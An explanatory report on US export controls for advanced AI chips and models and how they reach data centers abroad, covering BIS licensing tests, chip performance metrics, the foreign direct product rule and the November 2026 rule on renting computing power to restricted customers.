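# US export-control orders on AI chips and models, and their effect on data centers abroad

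## What the controls cover and who is subject to them

The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Under these export controls, a company needs a government license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. The rules also apply to some later movements outside the United States, so a company in Malaysia can need a US license to resell a server it already owns. The US government extended the controls in 2026. In June it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. In November it restricted data centers abroad from renting large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

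The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls on commercial technology. Congress gave BIS this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it amends often.

### The parts of an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of servers that hold specialized processors, with the power, cooling and networks they need. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its H100 and H200 belong to a generation called Hopper. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.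 The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Hopper chips, so a chip from a US supplier may reach a data center in Asia without entering the United States. US law can still cover such a chip through rules on foreign products made with US technology.

Buyers usually receive the chips inside servers. NVIDIA sells an eight-chip H100 server, and partner companies build others with one to eight chips. NVIDIA also supplies fast links between chips and the networking equipment that joins servers into a cluster. The Institute for Progress used data on 41 clusters to estimate that servers make up 71% of a cluster's amortized cost, networking between servers 19% and energy 10%. Most of the money therefore goes to hardware that the buyer physically holds after delivery.

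Supplying software involves a more continuous relationship with the buyer. The machines need system software, such as the drivers that let programs use the chips, and many buyers add a commercial package. One version of the H100 comes with a five-year subscription to Nvidia's AI Enterprise software, while buyers of the other version pay for it separately. The company running the site uses cloud management software to create accounts, assign machines to customers and meter their use. It can also split an H100 into as many as seven separate instances, so several customers can share one chip.

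The last layer is the AI model. A data center's customers may load the weights of their own model (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) onto the rented chips, or they may query a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers that the model's provider controls or contracts for. A provider of hosted models keeps much more control than a seller of chips. In June 2026 Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

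### Owner, operator, supplier and customer

Several companies are usually involved in one data center. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, its answers to questions about a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the computing hardware, secure the systems and have access to the computing power. Four roles cover most of what matters for export law.

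In a hypothetical data center in Malaysia, an investment fund that bought the chips is their owner, although it rents the building. A local cloud company is the operator, which runs the site and decides whose work goes on which machines. Nvidia and a server manufacturer are suppliers, and so is any company that provides the software or offers a hosted model from the site. A Chinese AI developer that rents a thousand of the chips over the internet is a customer. It has remote access to the chips but never possesses them. One company can fill more than one role. For example, a large US cloud provider with a site abroad may be owner, operator and supplier.

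The legal duty falls on whoever makes the transaction. The supplier that ships the chips to Malaysia is exporting them and needs a license if the rules require one. If the fund later sells some of them to a buyer in Vietnam, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the duty falls on the fund. A change of user or use inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and the duty can fall on the fund or the cloud company. Both can have these duties even if they are not American.

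The customer often doesn't have to apply for a license, but its identity can determine whether the other parties need one. This depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, as well as where the chips will be located. BIS requires a license to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Supplying a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a license, just as supplying the parent does. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that this requirement predates the January 2025 rule, so the government's later decision not to enforce that rule did not suspend the requirement.

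Since January 2026, exporters seeking the more lenient review now available for some chips bound for China have also had to give BIS a list of remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

### Control-list entries, licenses and review policy

Each entry in the EAR's list of controlled items has a code, a technical description, the reasons for control and the destinations that require a license. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Related entries ending in ".z" cover products that BIS classifies elsewhere, such as encryption equipment, when they perform as well as a 3A090 chip. An entry may also name license exceptions, which are standing permissions for exports that meet set conditions.

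If a company needs a license, its chance of getting one depends on the license review policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. For example, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to ship advanced chips to China. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations on the license list, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

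In January 2026, BIS moved exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters still need a license. They must also certify, among other things, that US customers will not face delays and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so an H200 bound for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a stricter review than one bound for China.

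Under an end-use control, a company needs a license because of how an item will be used or who will use it, even if the item could otherwise go to that country without one. The 2022 chip rule included an end-use control for supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing is another. BIS can also issue a binding instruction to a single company, as it did to Anthropic.

BIS can change these controls quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before acting. Both the January and the November 2026 rules took effect on the day of publication. Companies have complained about the pace. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay to its first chip rule would have given buyers in China time to stockpile.

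### How BIS measures a chip

BIS compares chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), so the industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, usually faster at the shorter ones, and the controls use the highest resulting TPP.

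For the main version of the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip zeros in the data, whereas BIS counts only the "dense" rate without it. Nvidia's competitor AMD makes the same correction in a footnote to AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*, where it halves Nvidia's published figures and arrives at 1,978.9. Published rates already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the factor of 2 is in the number and only the bit length remains:

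1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 16-bit rate gives almost the same result (989.4 × 16). The 64-bit rate, which matters for scientific simulation, gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, but BIS uses the highest value.

Entry 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Another paragraph covers some less powerful data-center chips. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

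TPP is a rough measure of chip performance. The Institute for Progress points out that it treats work at different bit lengths as equivalent, which overstates the performance of newer chips. By the Institute's figures, Nvidia's GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. The 4-bit figure gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times that of the H100, but it is only about two and a half times as fast on 8-bit work. As of December 2025, the Institute knew of no company using the extra 4-bit speed to train leading models. TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but according to Nvidia, its larger and faster memory lets it answer up to twice as many language-model queries. The January 2026 policy therefore sets two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

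A shipment or a whole facility is measured by its aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all its chips, as in the EAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces. An eight-chip H100 server has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. The November 2026 rule uses aggregate TPP to set its threshold for rented computing.

### Chronology

- October 7, 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
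- October 25, 2023: BIS published a revised rule that simplified the chip thresholds and extended the license requirement to many more countries.
- January 15, 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers for chip licensing, as Miller & Chevalier describe, and put the weights of certain advanced models under control.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule, in a press release that Pillsbury discusses, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule.
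- January 15, 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.
- June 12, 2026: Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after receiving an order that a US official, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), attributed to the Commerce Department.
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule took effect and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

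Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term does not imply that a model has passed any threshold of ability. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are the same kind of chips that earlier rules called advanced computing integrated circuits.

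Nearly all of these measures govern transactions, such as sales, shipments and changes of user. They deal less with equipment that is already installed and running. In guidance that Holland & Knight analyzed in June 2026, BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing the advanced chips they already had. BIS did not define a bona fide operator. Permission to keep using a chip also does not guarantee that anyone will repair it, update its software or keep providing the hosted models that the data center's customers use. A US government order telling a US supplier to stop providing these services could therefore affect a data center that the supplier does not own.

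## When US law follows a chip abroad

US export law reaches a server in a foreign data center only if the server is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is part 734 of the EAR, defines the phrase as covering the "items and activities over which BIS exercises regulatory jurisdiction". The EAR impose no duties on dealings outside that definition. If an item is covered, anyone dealing in it must check whether the particular transaction needs a license, and often it does not. A company that ships an ordinary desk lamp from Ohio to Canada, for example, is exporting an item subject to the EAR but needs no license. BIS uses the label EAR99 for such items, which are subject to the regulations but do not appear on the control list.

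A chip or server outside the United States can be subject to the EAR for any of three reasons:

- It is of US origin. BIS has jurisdiction over US-origin items wherever they are.
- A foreign manufacturer made it, but controlled US parts or software account for more than a set share of its value.
- A foreign manufacturer made it using specified US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from such technology.

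Everything physically inside the United States is subject to the EAR too, even goods in transit between two other countries. Published software and technology generally fall outside the EAR.

A US-origin item remains subject to the EAR regardless of how much time passes or how often it is resold. If a Malaysian company bought a network switch made in Texas in 2024, the switch will still be subject to the EAR in 2034. Most advanced AI chips are harder to classify as US-origin because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Exporters generally treat these chips as foreign products even if Nvidia designed them in California, so BIS's jurisdiction over them usually depends on the rules for foreign-made goods.

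### US content in foreign-made equipment

A foreign-made product can contain some US parts without becoming subject to the EAR. The permitted share is the de minimis level, and a company works it out by value:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product

The limit on controlled US parts is 25% for most destinations and 10% for countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and Cuba. A US part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a license to go to the finished product's destination, so the same product's controlled US share can differ from one destination to another.

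Suppose a Malaysian manufacturer builds a $50,000 storage system that contains $9,000 of US parts, all of which count as controlled. The manufacturer has to calculate the US share itself, which in this case is 18%. Under this rule, the system is not subject to the EAR if the manufacturer ships it to Kenya, but it is if the manufacturer ships it to Iran.

For some products BIS sets no de minimis level, so any amount of the relevant US content brings them under US export controls. These include certain powerful computers containing US semiconductors, when bound for particular destinations, and military goods with some kinds of US content bound for countries under a US arms embargo. The de minimis rule also doesn't cover US software that a company reexports separately from the machine it runs on. A cloud company in Malaysia that sends a US management program to its site in Vietnam therefore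 can't use the low US content of the servers there to exempt the program.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing narrowed the exemption further. Morrison Foerster describes it as a "see-through" provision, under which a company that knows a US-origin chip is going to a data center covered by the rule still needs a license even if it first builds the chip into a foreign server.

### The foreign direct product rule

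The important rule for most AI chips is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, in § 734.9(h) of the EAR. A direct product is something a manufacturer makes directly with a technology or piece of software. A chip is a direct product of both the software engineers used to lay out its circuits and the process technology the factory used to make it.

The rule works in three steps:

1. The foreign-made item must perform well enough to fall under entry 3A090 or 4A090, or under one of the related ".z" entries.
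2. It must be a direct product of technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR and appears in certain control-list entries for electronics, computing and telecommunications. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is a direct product of such US-origin technology or software, or that has a major component which is.
3. It must be going to a destination that the rule covers. The rule now covers every country.

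An H100 meets all of these conditions. Its TPP is well above the threshold in entry 3A090. US companies supply much of the world's chip-design software, and TSMC's factories use US tools to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. For the plant test, BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. A single essential machine can therefore bring a factory's advanced chips under the EAR, even if the machine came from a third country and the chips contain no US parts.

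BIS has several foreign direct product rules, and most are narrower than the advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h). The national security rule applies only when the product is going to a country in one of three listed groups. Others apply only when the transaction involves particular companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties to whom suppliers cannot ship specified items without a license. The advanced computing rule was also limited by destination until BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, made its scope worldwide. Morrison Foerster points out that this worldwide scope survived the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.

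An H100 that goes from Taiwan to a German company in Germany is subject to the EAR on arrival, even if that shipment needs no license. The German company would therefore need a license to sell the chip later to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

A data center operator cannot tell by looking at a chip which machines made it. BIS has published a model certificate that a supplier can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR if it later went to certain destinations or users. Suppliers do not have to provide the certificate, and BIS does not consider it a substitute for the buyer's other checks. BIS can also notify an individual company that particular foreign-made items are subject to these rules and need a license.

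### Controls on US persons

The rules described so far apply to the item wherever it goes, and they bind foreign companies as well as American ones. BIS also has a separate, narrower power over what US persons do, wherever they live. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

Under § 744.6 of the EAR, US persons need a license to support certain activities, even when none of the equipment involved is subject to the EAR. These include work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, as well as certain military-intelligence uses. In 2022 BIS extended the requirement to cover support for advanced chip manufacturing in China.

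A data center in Malaysia could in principle use only chips made without US technology, and its American chief engineer could still break US law by helping a Chinese military-intelligence agency use them. A Malaysian colleague doing the same work would not violate § 744.6 but would still have to follow the item-based rules when reselling a server subject to US export controls. BIS can also bind foreign persons directly through certain orders, such as a denial order, which bars a named party from trade in items subject to the EAR.

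### Resales, moves and new tenants

Because jurisdiction attaches to the item, every reexport or in-country transfer after a lawful first delivery is a new transaction under the EAR. A change of user or use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the equipment does not move.

Suppose a Malaysian investment fund owns a thousand H100s in Johor. If it sells them to another Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer because the end user changes. If it trucks them to its own building in Thailand, the move is a reexport, even though the fund still owns and uses them. Moving them to another of its buildings in Malaysia is not by itself a transfer, because neither the end user nor the end use changes. The fund may still need BIS's permission for that move if it received the chips under a license that named the original site.

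A new tenant that leases the servers and takes possession of them is a new end user. Until recently, a tenant that only sent computing jobs over the internet was treated differently. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2026, a data center that starts to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country has changed the end use of its chips and needs a license. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export.

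A later transaction is subject to the rules in force on the day it takes place. A company that received its chips without a license in 2025 may need one to sell them in 2027.

### Three tests for whether a license is required

Once a chip is subject to the EAR, the company has to consider where the chip is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Each of these can create a license requirement on its own.

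Under the destination test, whether a chip needs a license depends on the country it is going to. The November 2026 rule restored the license requirements that had applied before the AI Diffusion Rule to advanced chips going to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added five more countries. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns for the United States, and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology. D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are building some of the largest data center projects outside the United States and China.

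The headquarters test applies to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries, and to their subsidiaries, even when they operate in other countries. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) dates the test to November 17, 2023, when BIS added it to § 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the more powerful chips into § 742.6 and combined it with licensing for every country. When BIS decided not to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older test was still in force for places like Malaysia, which had not been on the list of controlled destinations. This remained unclear to some exporters for a year, until BIS replied on May 31, 2026 that the test applied in every country outside the United States.

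The guidance covered only chips in paragraph ".a" of the control-list entries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* adds that the same test applies to the less powerful chips in paragraph ".b", because the requirement for those had stayed in § 744.23.

The headquarters test can be hard for a supplier to apply. A company registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which may belong to a group run from Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

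The end-use test concerns what the recipient will do with the chip. Restricted uses include supercomputers, rented computing, weapons programs, and military intelligence. A company that passes the destination and headquarters tests can still need a license under the end-use test. For example, a US cloud provider in Ireland would have to consider who its large customers are.

### The license requirement for five countries

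On November 19, 2026, BIS began to require a license for advanced chips and related software and technology going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to users who could not get them directly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

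The requirement applies to exports and reexports to these countries and to transfers within them, so it affects the market in used equipment as well as new deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster also mentions a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way.

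No license is necessary under this requirement if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, provided the party making the export, reexport or transfer meets the reporting requirements. The reporting duty may therefore fall on a server manufacturer or distributor, even though the exclusion benefits the US company receiving the chips.

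This gives US cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft or Amazon can equip a site in Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Even cloud companies from allied countries such as Japan and Germany have to apply, because the exclusion covers only companies headquartered in the US. BIS presumably expects US companies to be easier to monitor and punish. Chinese users could still gain access to chips in these companies' data centers, so the end-use test continues to apply.

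Singapore and Malaysia responded cautiously. EconoTimes reported that two Singapore ministries were discussing the rule's scope with US authorities and looking for ways to keep access open for legitimate businesses. Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its own permit system, which since July 2025 has covered high-performance US AI chips leaving or passing through the country. A Malaysian company exporting these chips may therefore need both a Malaysian permit and a BIS license.

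### How BIS reviews applications

The effect of a license requirement depends heavily on how BIS treats the applications. For example, the January 2026 policy made it possible to export H200-class chips to China, but its scope is narrower than it first appears.

The more lenient case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to reexports, which here include exports from abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips shipped directly from there to China would not qualify for the lenient review. They must first come to the United States, where an independent laboratory checks their specifications. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time.

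The rule text in the Federal Register limits volume by aggregate computing power (TPP) rather than by the number of chips. For a given product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers since the product's launch. The exporter must also certify that production for China won't take factory capacity away from chips for US users.

Other conditions of the hardware license concern what happens after delivery, and some restrict models that did not exist when BIS granted the license. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and customer screening procedures, and confirm that no prohibited military user will get remote access. A recipient that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user the exporter did not disclose in the application. It also may not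 give prohibited users remote access to those models.

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. That figure is a poor measure of how many chips BIS will approve, since one application can cover a large shipment.

The following table shows how the rules treat an H200 in several situations, leaving aside any problem with the end use.

| Transaction | License needed? | Review policy |
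|---|---|---|
| Export from the United States to a user in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Reexport from another country to a user in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Delivery to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Delivery to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Case by case |
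| Delivery to a US-headquartered company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier meets the reporting requirements | None |
| Delivery to a German-owned company in Germany | No | None |

### Validated end users

Applying for a license for every shipment is slow, and a large data center receives chips over months or years. Under its validated end-user program, BIS examines a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved items to that buyer without individual licenses.

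BIS extended the program to data centers in autumn 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the new authorization was meant to "facilitate quick and reliable" exports of the items a data center needs. It covered the more powerful advanced chips, the computers containing them and the related ".z" items. Data centers in D:5 countries, including China, could not qualify.

The AI Diffusion Rule reorganized the program a few months later. It divided data center operators into universal validated end users, which could use one approval in many countries, and national validated end users, which needed a separate approval for each country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving trustworthy buyers access to large clusters of chips while keeping advanced AI from malicious actors.

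It is unclear how much of this arrangement remains. When BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the validated end-user provisions. If BIS only undid the January 2025 changes, the simpler 2024 authorization would be available again. An operator would need to check the amended text and ask BIS whether either version is open to new applicants.

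Validated status brings continuing obligations. The program's general rules allow BIS to inspect a company's records and review its compliance on site, and BIS can withdraw the status. It did so in 2025 for chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, giving the companies about four months' notice. The withdrawals involved factories, not data centers, but they show the risk of planning a ten-year investment around a standing approval.

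Ordinary licenses can carry similar conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes approvals subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and notes that BIS expects recipients of chips under the January 2026 policy to vet their own customers and end users. The US government has also attached conditions to approvals as part of agreements with other governments. Each arrangement has much the same effect on an operator, which gets its chips but has to keep screening customers and accounting for the hardware for as long as the approval requires.

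### Four cases

Nvidia designs an H100, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Malaysian company with no foreign parent buys it for a site in Johor. The chip is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, even if it never enters the United States. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the supplier could in practice deliver it without a license because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement. The supplier now needs a license, and BIS will consider the application case by case. Chips that the company lawfully installed before the change do not need a new license to stay where they are.

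If the same chip is supplied to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, it is subject to the EAR for the same reason. Since November 2023, the supplier has needed a license because the parent company is headquartered in China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The subsidiary may try to rent the same amount of computing power from the Malaysian company instead. No chip would change hands, but the rental could trigger the new end-use control if it is large enough.

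*A chip resold within one country.* The Malaysian company sells its H100s to another Malaysian company in 2027. The seller needs a US license even though nothing crosses a border and no American takes part, because the chips are subject to the EAR and the five-country requirement covers transfers within Malaysia. It would not need a license if the buyer had a US parent and the seller met the reporting requirements. The same sale in Germany between two German companies would not need a license, but a sale to a Chinese company's German subsidiary would.

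Whether US law covers a Chinese-designed chip depends on how the designer and the factory worked. If TSMC makes a powerful AI chip for a Chinese designer, the chip is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, and TSMC needs a license to deliver it. Because a factory may not know what a customer's design is for, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data center chips unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a license requirement.

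A chip designed and made entirely in China can also be subject to the EAR if the designer used specified US software or the factory used essential equipment derived from US technology. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips likely met these conditions, and that companies using them risked violating US export controls. A data center in Malaysia that buys Huawei chips to avoid US jurisdiction may therefore still be subject to it. The chips would be outside the EAR if their makers had used no relevant US technology and the chips contained no significant US content, but an operator would find this very hard to prove.

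### The objection to extraterritorial reach

Many governments accept that a country may control what leaves its territory. The objection to the EAR is that BIS also regulates sales between two foreign companies in a foreign country. States ordinarily base jurisdiction on territory or on the nationality of the people involved, and regulating a sale because of the chip being sold fits neither basis.

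The European Community made this argument formally in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. It said that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their presence abroad gives the United States no authority over the people who hold them. That September, a Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of a US company to deliver its goods despite the American ban. The United States lifted the pipeline restrictions two months later.

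The objection applies more strongly to some current rules than to others. A buyer of a US-made server is at least buying a US product and can learn about the conditions before paying. The connection to the US is much weaker when a chip has no US parts and is subject to the EAR only because a factory used one essential machine derived from US technology. The exclusion for US-headquartered companies is open to a different objection because BIS justifies the five-country requirement by the risk of diversion but exempts buyers based on their nationality.

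The US government replies that its jurisdiction follows the technology. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on "sensitive American technology". The practical argument is that if US control ended when a chip reached its first foreign destination, a Chinese company could ask a middleman in any uncontrolled country to buy chips and send them on, and a limit on direct sales to China would achieve very little.

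This argument explains why the United States wants such rules, but it does not by itself oblige other countries to accept them. Any country with an important technology could make the same argument. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1% of the product's value. The measure, which China suspended the next month, relied on much the same theory of jurisdiction as the US rules.

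The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in part 734 of the EAR that a company that complies with the regulations must still meet its obligations under foreign law, so a company may face conflicting duties. If it depends on US technology, it is likely to follow the US rules. BIS can put a foreign reseller on the Entity List without taking it to court, and a cloud company that loses its supply of Nvidia chips would gain little from being right about international law. BIS also put pressure on governments in November 2026, when it warned that countries tolerating evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or further limits on chips.

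## Renting computing power to customers in restricted countries

Until November 2026, a data center outside the United States could usually rent advanced chips to a Chinese company without a US license, but a supplier needed a license to sell that company the same chips. The rules differed because the EAR control items, and BIS had long treated computing time as a service. The rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026 keeps part of this position but requires a license for the chips used for large rentals.

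### Computing time as a service

In January 2009, BIS addressed grid and cloud computing in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it reads the regulations. The EAR govern exports of commodities, software and technology, and a company that only provides computing capacity sends its customer none of these. It runs the customer's program on the customer's data and returns the results. BIS concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR. If the data were controlled, BIS regarded the customer as the exporter.

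BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. According to Wiley, this meant that, before the November rule, US export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

The position never covered everything a cloud company does. Delivering the chips to the data center was still an export or reexport, as was sending customers controlled software to download. The limits on US persons also applied, so an American engineer could not knowingly help a customer design a nuclear weapon on rented machines.

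AI made the distinction between renting and buying chips less meaningful. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished weights to its own servers and run them after the rental ends. Unlike an owner, it can't resell the chips, and the operator can disconnect it. But if the rental lasts long enough to finish the training, the company has most of what it would have gained by buying.

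### The gap between buying and renting

The headquarters test was partly aimed at Chinese cloud companies abroad. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China with a site in another country. A supplier needed a license to supply chips to that site, but the test did not clearly apply to a Malaysian-owned data center that bought the same chips and rented them to the same Chinese company.

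The Wall Street Journal described such an arrangement in November 2025. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and the Shanghai AI company INF Tech was to use them from China. The chips would stay in Jakarta under Indonesian ownership. US lawmakers also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company with large Nvidia purchases and Chinese connections.

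There were arguments for leaving the gap open. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, and its rent pays for data centers that run on American technology. The US government can also press an operator to end a rental, which is easier than recovering chips that are already in China. These arguments are strongest if someone monitors what the customer does. But operators often know little about their customers' work, and before November 2026 they had no general duty to report large Chinese rentals to BIS.

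### Earlier attempts to close the gap

BIS acknowledged the problem in October 2023, when it asked for public comments on how to deal with Chinese companies' use of rented infrastructure. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The proposal mainly covered American companies and their resellers, so it would have done little about an independent operator in Malaysia.

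On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models for companies from China and other D:5 countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes this statement and other announcements from that day, including the warning about Huawei chips.

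In the policy statement, BIS explained how existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to cloud providers, but it did not create a new license requirement. A supplier could need a license to ship chips to a foreign provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve one of these purposes. An operator that already had the chips could need a license before using them this way, because this would be an in-country transfer. US persons could also need a license to support the training in other ways. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not broken a rule.

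This did not affect most commercial rentals. A Malaysian operator that rented 5,000 chips to a Chinese company developing a shopping assistant had no obvious need for a license, unless it knew the chips would be used for military or weapons purposes. That is hard to know when the same model can write advertisements and analyze satellite images.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled item as well as its export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS could then require a license for remote access without having to show that chips had moved or that their use had changed. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate. It does not appear to have become law.

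BIS has regulated some remote access through license conditions, such as the customer screening in the Federal Register text of its January 2026 policy. Those conditions apply only to chips that go to China or Macau.

### What § 744.24 requires

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the rule would prevent Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely through data centers in other countries. The published rule is narrower because it requires a license only above a certain amount of computing power, and BIS can grant that license.

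BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may matter to companies with questions about the wording, because BIS has to answer those questions but did not draft the rule.

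The new § 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control. It requires a company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the company knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted customers. A restricted customer is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

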